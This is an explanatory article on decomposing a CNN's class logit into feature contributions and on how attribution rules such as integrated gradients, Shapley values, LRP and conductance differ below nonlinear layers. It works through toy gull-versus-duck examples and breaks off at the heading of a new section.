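# Splitting a CNN's prediction into signed feature contributions, and testing whether the split is faithful

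## What it means to split a CNN's output into contributions

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model used mostly on images. A CNN that classifies photographs computes one number for each class it has learned, such as "gull", "duck" or "ferry", and returns the class with the highest number. Each number depends on millions of learned parameters, and listing them would tell a person very little about why the CNN classified a particular photograph as a gull. One family of explanations instead uses features from part-way through the computation, such as a pattern detector that responds to birds' heads. It writes the class's number as a sum with one signed term, called a contribution, for each feature. The sum for "gull" might include one contribution from the head, one from the wing and one from the water behind the bird.

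### From pixels to a probability

A CNN processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has filters, small grids of learned numbers that slide over the layer's input. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. A high result means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The results for all positions form a feature map, which shows roughly where the pattern occurs. Most CNNs then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The value that a filter or other unit takes on a given image is its activation. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours. Later filters, which take earlier feature maps as input, can respond to something like a beak or a wheel, though ordinary training doesn't force a filter to match anything people have a word for.

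Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing groups of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Global average pooling averages each whole map, leaving one number per filter. The last part of the network uses these numbers to compute the logits, one per class, which can be any real number. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit is also the most probable one (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

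### The case in which the sum is exact

The part of the network that computes the logit from the chosen features is its head (no relation to the gull's head below). In the simplest case the head is one linear layer on top of globally pooled activations. It holds a weight for each pair of filter and class, plus one constant per class, the bias:

logit = bias + weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …

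The network computes its output as a sum with one term per filter, so an explanation only has to list the terms. For example, a toy network that tells gulls from ducks has three filters in its last convolutional layer, which respond to birds' heads, birds' wings and water. On one photograph, their pooled activations are 2, 1 and 3.

| Feature | Activation | Gull weight | Gull term | Duck weight | Duck term |
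|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Water | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Bias | | | −1.0 | | −0.6 |
| **Logit** | | | **3.7** | | **2.0** |

Softmax over these two logits gives "gull" a probability of about 0.85.

The bias, which belongs to no feature, is the logit the head would produce if all three activations were zero. This all-zero state is the baseline for the three terms. The terms add up to 3.7 − (−1.0) = 4.7, the gull logit minus its value at the baseline. This equality is called completeness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that produce such sums, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call it the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

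Even here, the split has two limits. The sum is exact only for the pooled activations, so it doesn't show how the many nonlinear layers before them produced the water activation of 3. It also requires a particular architecture, which some well-known networks lack. To give older CNNs this structure, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the fully connected layers at the end with global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The share of images on which the top answer was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to 44.9 per cent. If the head keeps its hidden layers and their ReLUs, there is no fixed weight to multiply each activation by, and the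 explanation needs another rule for assigning credit.

### Why the logit and not the probability

The gull logit, the score before softmax, is a better quantity to split than the 0.85 probability the user sees. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probability of "gull" also depends on every other class's logit. If the duck logit fell from 2.0 to 0 while the gull logit stayed the same, the probability of "gull" would rise from 0.85 to 0.98 with no new evidence for a gull. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early work on visualising classifiers, uses the score before softmax when generating an image typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the score before softmax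 for the same reason.

There is also a practical reason to split the logit rather than the probability. Many methods derive contributions from gradients, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The slope of a class's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), as Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* For the gull, the slope is 0.13. If the gull logit led by 10 instead of 1.7, the slope would be about 0.00005, and every feature would seem almost irrelevant because the probability was so close to 1.

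Lerma and Lucas nevertheless favour the probability in general, except mainly for methods that suffer from these vanishing gradients. Their objection to the logit is serious. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount differs from image to image. For example, subtracting 0.8 from both classes' water weights in the gull network changes the gull's weight to −0.4 and the duck's to −0.1. The logits become 1.3 and −0.4, but the gap between them is still 1.7. The probabilities stay the same on every photograph, yet water's contribution to "gull" changes from +1.2 to −1.2. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks.

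The problem also occurs in real models. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which deals with language models, reports that the raw logit of the target word in GPT-2 is around −100, so splitting it mostly explains an arbitrary offset. The paper first subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary. For a classifier with two plausible answers, it is simpler to split the difference between their logits, because any shift common to both cancels. The gull logit minus the duck logit is 1.7, which splits into +2.0 for the head, +1.0 for the wing, −0.9 for the water and −0.4 for the biases. The water term is negative because water raises the duck logit more than it raises the gull logit. The difference and its split are the same in both versions of the network.

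Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, found the same pattern in real birds. The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala both have blue bodies, and explanations of either logit on one photograph highlight nearly the same region. Explaining the difference moves the highlight to the wings, where the species differ. To measure the gain they masked the 5 per cent of pixels that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how much further the network's confidence fell for the true species than for its look-alike. On a set of 525 bird species this figure rose from 0.174 to 0.192 when they switched a standard method to the difference. That is a modest gain, on a measure that rewards the very contrast the method looks for. (By default they subtract only 0.6 of the rival's logit, so a common shift does not cancel completely.)

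The effect of this choice is clearer in language models than in CNNs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) holds everything else fixed and ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on an output word's logit, probability, and log probability. The rank correlations between the three lists lie between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. Among CNN methods, *Score-CAM* (2019) weights feature maps by the score after softmax, because the logit version highlighted both animals in a picture of a dog and a cat when the target was "cat". *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) finds drawbacks to both the logit and the softmax score and proposes a third quantity that combines them. The logit remains the usual choice for additive explanations because it is the last quantity the network computes as a sum. A single logit is the score of one class,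 so explaining why the network chose gull over duck requires decomposing the difference between the two classes' logits.

### The same sum, arranged by place

Global average pooling is itself a sum, over positions in the feature map, and this permits a second way of grouping the terms. Zhou and colleagues built their method, class activation mapping, on it. Suppose that each feature map in the gull network has just four cells. The head filter has the values 6 and 2 in the two upper cells and zero below, the wing filter has a 4 at the upper right only, and the water filter has a 6 in each lower cell. The averages are 2, 1 and 3, as before. Multiplying each cell by the filter's gull weight and dividing by four gives the following:

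| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | **3.0** |
| Wing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **1.2** |
| **Total** | **2.25** | **1.25** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **4.7** |

The right-hand column holds each feature's contribution. The bottom row holds the class activation map, which has one value per location. The column and the row each sum to 4.7, and adding the bias gives the logit of 3.7.

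The map's value at each location is the sum, over all filters, of the filter's weight times its activation there. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and describe the pooling as an average, but write it as a plain sum. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which applies the method in epilepsy research, includes the division by the number of cells. This division rescales the whole map without changing its pattern, but it is needed for the cells to add up to the logit.

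### A heatmap and a list of contributions

Software usually stretches the bottom row of such a table to the size of the photograph and lays it over the picture in colour as a heatmap, which shows where in the image the score came from. Zhou and colleagues tested the locations in their maps by drawing boxes around the bright regions and comparing them with boxes that people had drawn. They counted an image as an error if none of five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. Their best network, trained only on class labels, failed on 37.1 per cent of the test images, close to the 34.2 per cent for an AlexNet whose training had included the boxes.

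However, this result splits the logit only by location. The upper right cell of the gull map is 1.25, the sum of 0.75 from the head filter and 0.50 from the wing filter, but the heatmap shows only the total. For "duck", the same cell is −0.25, the sum of +0.25 from the head filter and −0.50 from the wing filter. Grad-CAM, the best-known descendant of class activation mapping, would show this cell as blank because it applies a ReLU to the finished map. The usual display also rescales the colours for each image, as Cai describes, so brightness no longer corresponds to a fixed number of logit units.

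Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, object that heatmaps are qualitative and do not show which concepts the network detected. The right-hand column shows which features contribute and how much (the head filter contributes 3.0 of 4.7), but not where they appear, since water would contribute 1.2 from any corner of the picture. With a linear last layer, we can report both contributions and locations. Each row of the table is a small heatmap for one feature, and *Interpretable Basis Decomposition* prints these maps next to the contributions, using named concepts in place of raw filters.

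### What a reader has to know about such a sum

A published list of contributions looks much the same whether it came directly from a linear layer or from a long chain of approximations. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for authors, grouped under the question, the method and the evidence. The checklist is not an agreed standard, but it covers what a reader needs to find out about any such split.

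The contributions can depend on the rule used to compute them. In the gull example, each contribution was weight times activation, with zero as the baseline. Below a nonlinear head, there are several possible rules, and they can divide the same total differently.

To interpret the contributions, the reader also has to know which number they add up to (a logit, a difference of logits, or a probability), which baseline they are measured against, and what each feature responds to. A label such as "water" is a person's description of a filter, which may respond just as strongly to an overcast sky.

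Checking that the contributions add up to the right total is a weak test of a split. Contributions of 2.0, 0.7 and 2.0 for head, wing and water also sum to 4.7, and a birdwatcher might find them plausible, but they are not faithful to what this network computes. Setting the water activation to zero and running the network's head again lowers the gull logit from 3.7 to 2.5, a drop of 1.2 rather than the 2.0 assigned to water.

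## Rules for assigning credit below a nonlinear layer

In a head with hidden layers and ReLUs, the effect of one filter can depend on the others, because a ReLU passes on a change only while its input is positive. The common rules for dividing the logit agree when the head is linear but can differ a lot when it is nonlinear.

For example, suppose the gull network's head now contains a hidden unit that adds the activation of the bird's-head filter, *a*, to that of the wing filter, *b*, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. Its output is max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), which is zero unless *a* + *b* exceeds 2. On the photograph of the gull, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so the output is 1. For simplicity, let this output be the entire gull logit. How much of the 1 should be credited to *a*, and how much to *b*?

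### The total and the baseline

Call the head *g*, the activations it receives *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and their baseline values *z*′₁ to *z*′ₙ. The contributions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are complete if

*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ = *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)

With a baseline of zero for both filters, the example unit outputs max(0, −2) = 0, so the total to divide is 1 − 0 = 1.

Zero is a natural baseline for a filter followed by a ReLU, since it means the filter detected nothing. However, there may be no photograph that puts every filter at zero at once. A common alternative is the average activation over many photographs, which compares the gull picture with a typical one. The choice of baseline changes the contributions even in a linear head. If the water filter in the original gull network averages 2 across photographs, water's contribution falls from 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 0.4.

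In the hidden unit the effect is larger. A baseline of *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 also gives an output of 0, so the total is still 1. But *a* gets all the credit and *b* gets none, because *b* is at its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit when the baseline is zero, but the second gets all of it when the first is already 1 in the baseline. Neither split is a mistake, because each compares the same prediction with a different starting point.

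A feature at its baseline gets no credit, even if the network relies on it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes this problem for pixels. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel gets a contribution of zero, even in a photograph of a blackbird. The same happens with filters. If the lack of a duck's bill is part of the network's evidence for "gull", a bill filter with zero activation still gets no share of the logit when the baseline is zero.

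### Slope, removal and insertion

The cheapest rule is gradient times activation, which needs one backward pass through the head:

*c*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ × ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ

The gradient ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ is the slope of the logit with respect to feature *i*. The example unit is active, so the slope is 1 for both filters, and their contributions are 2 and 1. These add up to 3, but the logit is 1.

Removal sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others as they are, and records the drop in the logit:

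*c*ᵢ = *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z* with *z*′ᵢ in place of *z*ᵢ)

Without *a* the unit computes max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, and without *b* it computes max(0, 2 − 2) = 0. Removing either input reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each contributes 1 and the contributions add up to 2.

Insertion starts from the other end. It takes the baseline state, adds a single feature, and records the rise:

*c*ᵢ = *g*(*z*′ with *z*ᵢ in place of *z*′ᵢ) − *g*(*z*′)

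Neither filter lifts the unit above zero on its own, so the contributions are 0 and 0.

If the head receives whole feature maps instead of pooled averages, each filter has one activation per position. Gradient times activation is then computed at each position and summed over the map, while removal and insertion act on the whole map at once.

For a linear head all three rules give the same answer. The slope is the filter's weight, *w*ᵢ, everywhere, so gradient times activation gives *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. Setting *z*ᵢ to zero lowers the logit by exactly *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, whatever the other features are, and adding *z*ᵢ to an all-zero state raises it by the same amount. (With a nonzero baseline, the gradient rule has to use *z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ instead of *z*ᵢ to keep up with the other two.)

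*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out a link that helps to explain why the methods give different credits below a nonlinear layer. Removal with a zero baseline, like gradient times activation, multiplies the activation by a slope. Removal uses the average slope as the feature goes from zero to its actual value. With *b* fixed at 1, the unit's slope in *a* is 0 while *a* is below 1 and 1 above it, so the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the credit for *a* is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Insertion uses the average slope with the other features absent, which is 0 here. Gradient times activation uses the slope at the photograph itself. In a linear head, these slopes are all the same.

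### What is left over, and where it comes from

If the head's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the gap left by gradient times activation has an exact explanation. Take a head without any biases first. Multiplying all its activations by a positive number *k* multiplies the input of every ReLU by *k*, so no ReLU switches on or off, and the logit is multiplied by *k* as well:

*g*(*kz*) = *k* × *g*(*z*)

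Differentiating both sides with respect to *k* and setting *k* = 1 gives

Σ *z*ᵢ × ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ = *g*(*z*)

So gradient times activation is complete for a ReLU head without biases, measured from zero. (Sarpong and Commey list the rule as complete only for linear functions, which is too strict.)

Now give the head biases β₁ to βₘ. Scaling them by *k* together with the activations again scales the logit by *k*, and the same differentiation yields

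*g*(*z*) = Σ *z*ᵢ × ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ + Σ βⱼ × ∂*g*/∂βⱼ

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states this identity for a whole network and its input pixels. It also holds for a head and the activations it receives. The second sum is the remainder and contains only bias terms. The example unit has one bias, −2, with a slope of 1, so the identity becomes 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

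In the linear gull head, the remainder was the class's bias, −1.0 on every photograph. Behind a ReLU, the remainder varies with the photograph. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.5, the unit would be off, all the slopes would be zero, and the remainder would be 0 instead of −2. The remainder of −2 also differs from the logit at the baseline, which is 0 in both cases. This is because gradient times activation extends the sloping part of the function back to zero, where the extended line has a value of −2 but the unit's actual output is 0.

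The remainder is often too large to ignore. Many CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages recorded during training, and those averages act as extra biases. Srinivas and Fleuret report that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

They keep the bias terms as separate contributions, assign each one to the unit that holds the bias, and call the whole collection "full-gradients". In the example, *a* gets 2, *b* gets 1 and the hidden unit gets −2. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at every position, so its terms form a map that can be displayed like a feature map. The contributions now sum exactly to the logit, but some of them belong to units that were not on the list of features to be explained, and people may have no name for those units.

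Full-gradients sum exactly to the logit, but the FullGrad heatmap that Srinivas and Fleuret build from them does not. They take absolute values and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before adding the maps up.

### Averaging over routes from the baseline

Another way to get a complete sum, without extra rows for the biases, is to move the features step by step from the baseline to their actual values and credit each change in the logit to the feature that moved. The changes add up to *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) along any path.

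The split, however, depends on the route. If *a* rises from 0 to 2 first, the unit's output stays at 0, so *a* receives no credit. When *b* then rises from 0 to 1, the output rises to 1, and *b* receives all of that credit. If *b* rises first, *b* receives no credit and *a* receives 1.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages over all the orders in which features can be switched on. The two orders above give 0.5 and 0.5. For *n* features the formula is

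*c*ᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *g*(*S* and *i*) − *g*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of features without *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *g*(*S*) is the logit when the features in *S* have their actual values and all others are at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The term for an empty *S* is insertion, and the term for *S* containing all the other features is removal. With only two features there are no other terms, so the Shapley value is the average of insertion and removal. Neither filter has any effect here without the other, and the Shapley value divides such joint effects equally.

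Computing Shapley values exactly requires the logit for all 2ⁿ combinations of n features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A convolutional layer can have hundreds of filters, so in practice researchers sample random feature orders and average the results.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for input pixels, takes a single route, the straight line on which all features rise in proportion. Applied to the head's activations, it multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by its average slope along that line:

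*c*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ (*z*′ + *t*(*z* − *z*′)) d*t*

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At point *t* on the line, the logit changes at the rate Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ) × ∂*g*/∂*z*ᵢ, and integrating this rate over *t* from 0 to 1 gives the total change, *g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′).

In the example, *a* + *b* equals 3*t*, which exceeds 2 only in the last third of the line. The average slope is therefore 1/3 for both filters, and the contributions are 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and 1 × 1/3 = 0.33.

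Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points, usually between 20 and 300, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough. With ten evenly spaced points, at *t* = 0.05, 0.15 and so on, the unit is on at three of them, so the contributions are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. With a single point at the photograph itself, the method reduces to gradient times activation.

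### Passing relevance down layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the logit. The logit starts with a "relevance" equal to its own value. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they put in:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ ) × *R*ⱼ

In this formula, *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the upper layer, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* adds to the input of unit *j*. LRP usually continues down to the pixels, but to explain filters, one stops at their layer and sums the relevance over each feature map.

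The name covers several rules that give different results. The formula above leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the example unit divides its relevance of 1 in the ratio 2 to 1 and passes on 0.67 and 0.33. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the denominator also includes the bias, which makes it 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 for the example unit. The filters then receive 2 and 1, and the bias absorbs −2.

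These numbers match those for gradient times activation because, as Ancona and colleagues prove, their version of the ε-rule is equivalent to that method whenever ReLUs are the only nonlinearities. At each nonlinearity, the ε-rule in effect multiplies by output divided by input. For a ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through a series expansion. The equivalence fails for other nonlinearities. A sigmoid, for example, outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule gave meaningless results on networks with such units.

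Other LRP rules give more weight to positive inputs or treat positive and negative ones separately, and practitioners often use different rules in different layers. "We used LRP" therefore doesn't specify which sum was computed. Sarpong and Commey describe LRP as complete by construction, but this holds for the filters only if neither a bias nor the constant ε absorbs any relevance.

DeepLIFT, a related method, also runs the network on the baseline. At each nonlinearity, it multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input. For the example unit, this ratio is (1 − 0) / (1 − (−2)) = 1/3, which again gives 0.67 and 0.33. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates integrated gradients well. It can lose completeness in networks that multiply activations together.

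All these results are for the same unit, the same photograph and the same zero baseline:

| Rule | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 1 | 3 (remainder −2) |
| LRP, ε-rule with bias in the denominator | 2 | 1 | 3 (bias absorbs −2) |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| LRP, bias left out | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
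| DeepLIFT | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

### Conductance: following the image into the hidden layer

The straight line from zero runs through combinations of activations that no image may ever produce. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed, draws the straight line in the space of images instead. The baseline is an image *x*′, for instance a black one, and the photograph *x* gradually fades in from it. Conductance measures how much of the resulting change in the output *F* passes through a given hidden unit. For unit *j*, with activation *z*ⱼ, it is

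Condⱼ = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*z*ⱼ) × (∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) d*t*

where *i* runs over the pixels and the slopes are those at the partly faded image *x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′). A filter's conductance is the sum over all the units in its feature map.

Completeness follows from summing the conductances of all the units in the layer and moving that sum inside the integral. By the chain rule, Σⱼ (∂*F*/∂*z*ⱼ) × (∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ) = ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, so each pixel contributes (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*. This is the pixel's ordinary integrated gradient, and these gradients add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) across all pixels. The proof requires every connection from the pixels to the logit to pass through the chosen layer. If a shortcut bypasses the layer, the layer's conductances omit the part of the total that passes through the shortcut.

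Summing over the pixels first in the formula for conductance gives the factor Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ, which is the rate at which unit *j*'s activation changes as the picture fades in. So conductance is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, taken along the curve that the activations follow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved this equivalence in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) and used it to compute conductance with standard gradient operations. The original implementation needed custom operations and scaled poorly.

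The curve can greatly affect how credit is split. If the bird's-head filter reaches its full value of 2 while the picture is still dim and the wing filter responds only afterwards, conductance gives 0 to *a* and 1 to *b*, whereas the straight line in activation space gave 0.67 and 0.33. Conductance's advantage is that the network produces these activations for some image, although that image is a darkened photograph of a kind that was probably not in the training data. With a linear head, the curve makes no difference, and each filter gets its weight times the change in its activation from the baseline image.

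Dhamdhere and colleagues motivate conductance with saturation, where further changes in a feature have no effect on the output. In their example, an input *x* = 1 feeds a hidden unit *y* = 2*x*, and the output is min(*y*, 1). (They print "max", but their numbers fit only "min".) At *x* = 1, the hidden unit is 2, the output is 1, and the slope with respect to *y* is 0. Gradient times activation therefore assigns *y* a contribution of 0, even though the output would be 0 if *y* were 0. Conductance follows *x* from 0 to 1. In the first half of the path, *y* and the output both rise from 0 to 1. In the second half, *y* rises to 2 but the output stays at 1, so the total contribution of *y* is 1.

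Full-gradients handle the same function differently. A ReLU network can compute min(*y*, 1) as 1 − max(0, 1 − *y*). Once *y* passes 1, the ReLU is off and the only active term is the constant 1. Srinivas and Fleuret, who use this function to discuss saturation, assign the entire output to that bias and none to the input. Their sum is also complete, and it needs no baseline. But conductance is probably more useful here for someone asking whether the feature mattered.

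Some evidence suggests that the choice of rule matters in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored the filters of a large CNN with several rules, kept only the highest-scoring ones for a group of five classes, and trained a small classifier on them. Over four such groups, classifiers using five filters averaged 68.9 per cent accuracy with filters chosen by conductance, 56.9 per cent with gradient times activation, and 46.5 per cent with activation alone. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points to about 3. This experiment tests which filters are useful for recognising a class, but it doesn't show that the contributions on any one photograph have the right size.

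### Can axioms pick one rule?

A tempting way to choose is to write down properties that any reasonable rule should have and see which rules survive. Completeness is one such axiom. Four others appear in most lists:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the logit gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its contributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions.
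- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal contributions.

Gradient times activation, removal and insertion all fail completeness in the example. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy every property on the list. Each is provably the only rule of its kind to do so, but the two divide credit for the example unit differently.

The two methods differ in which features they count as "interchangeable". The Shapley value depends only on what the output is when each feature is on or off. Neither filter does anything alone and the two together produce 1, so they have to get equal shares. Integrated gradients must treat two features equally only if they also have the same activation. Here *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the axiom doesn't apply.

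To justify integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which assign credit by tracking changes along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They took the result from work on cost sharing in economics. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it doesn't carry over to neural networks. In the cost-sharing problem, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's logit can fall as a feature rises.

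Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back. In the example unit, *b* first rises to 2 while *a* stays at 0, and the output stays at 0. Then *a* rises to 2, which raises the output to 2. Finally, *b* falls back to 1, which lowers the output to 1. The contributions are 2 for *a* and −1 for *b*. They sum to the output, but *b* gets a negative contribution even though increasing *b* never lowers the output. Conductance can have the same problem, because a filter's activation may not rise steadily as an image fades in.

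Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that forbids negative contributions when the model never decreases in any feature. The remaining rules are averages over monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. These include both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, so even the corrected theorem doesn't single out either one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients, but only within a class of methods fixed in advance. For conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues offer no uniqueness theorem and argue only that the definition is mathematically natural. Implementation invariance would be hard to extend to hidden units anyway, since they are part of the implementation.

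Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) start from other axioms in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* and prove that a different family of measures is the only one that satisfies them. These measures average a hidden unit's slope over a chosen set of inputs, without multiplying by the activation. Averaged along the straight line from zero, both filters in the example would score one third. The scores describe sensitivity and need not add up to the logit.

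Some desirable properties are incompatible. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that an attribution with one number per input cannot, in general, be complete and also depend only on the linear piece of the function on which the input lies. Their example is a function that equals *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) lie on the same piece, where *x*₁ has three times the slope of *x*₂. Integrated gradients from zero gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at the nearer point, but 10 and 6 at the farther one. Srinivas and Fleuret find this change in ranking counter-intuitive. One could reply that a rule that accounts for the whole change from the baseline should also reflect the first region on the path from the baseline to the input.

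Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms themselves. They show that for a smooth model, any rule satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a correction. If the rule is also stable under small changes to the model, the correction is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's maximum curvature. For a nearly linear model, every such rule is therefore close to gradient times activation, and they suggest it may inherit that method's known defects.

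The argument is weaker for ReLU heads. The proposed extension smooths the network slightly and then lets the smoothing shrink. But as the smoothing shrinks, the bend in each ReLU sharpens and its curvature increases, so the bound grows without limit and does not constrain the unsmoothed network. In the example unit, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy the three axioms, yet they give *a* 0.5 and 0.67, while gradient times activation gives it 2.

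Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to keep only linearity. They first define contributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside. Since a sum of such boxes can approximate any continuous model, linearity then fixes the contributions for the rest. With their introductory definition, a feature's contribution is the model's output at that feature's actual value, averaged over all values of the other features. If both activations in the example can range from 0 to 2, *a* gets 1 and *b* gets 0.25. These add up to 1.25, so completeness no longer holds, and the result depends on the assumed range. Different definitions for the boxes lead to different existing methods, so the framework still requires a choice of definition, though it makes that choice explicit at the start.

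### Reporting the choices

If no axiom settles the matter, a published sum has to come with the choices behind it. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between methods to five of them:

- the value function, which defines what the model outputs when a feature is absent
- the reference, which is the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs on which a method tests the model
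- the conservation rule, which governs how methods such as LRP hand a quantity down through the layers

The value function may need the most explanation. It can replace an absent filter's activation with zero, or average the logit over real images in which the remaining filters have their present values. If heads and wings usually appear together, averaging lets the wing filter's activation partly substitute for the missing head filter's, so the two methods give different Shapley values for the same network.

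Their checklist turns these choices into items to report. Under the question, authors state the model, the output they split, what counts as a feature, how they display the result, and the baseline. Under the method, they give the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the details of any approximation, including random seeds. Under the evidence, they report a sanity check (for instance, whether the contributions change when the network's weights are random), measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply. For the example, "Shapley value of the gull logit, two filters, zero baseline, exact" would cover most of the first two groups, while "Contributions of the two filters" could describe any row of the table above.

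These disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They advise researchers who find such a conflict to check that both methods split the same output into the same kind of features, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure the approximation error. They say researchers should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

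They also conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices, which seems too strong. With a common baseline, removal, insertion, the Shapley value and integrated gradients must agree on a linear head. If they differ, as they do for max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), the head is not linear between the baseline and the photograph. A gap between removal and insertion shows, more specifically, that the effect of one filter depends on the others.

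## Features that act jointly

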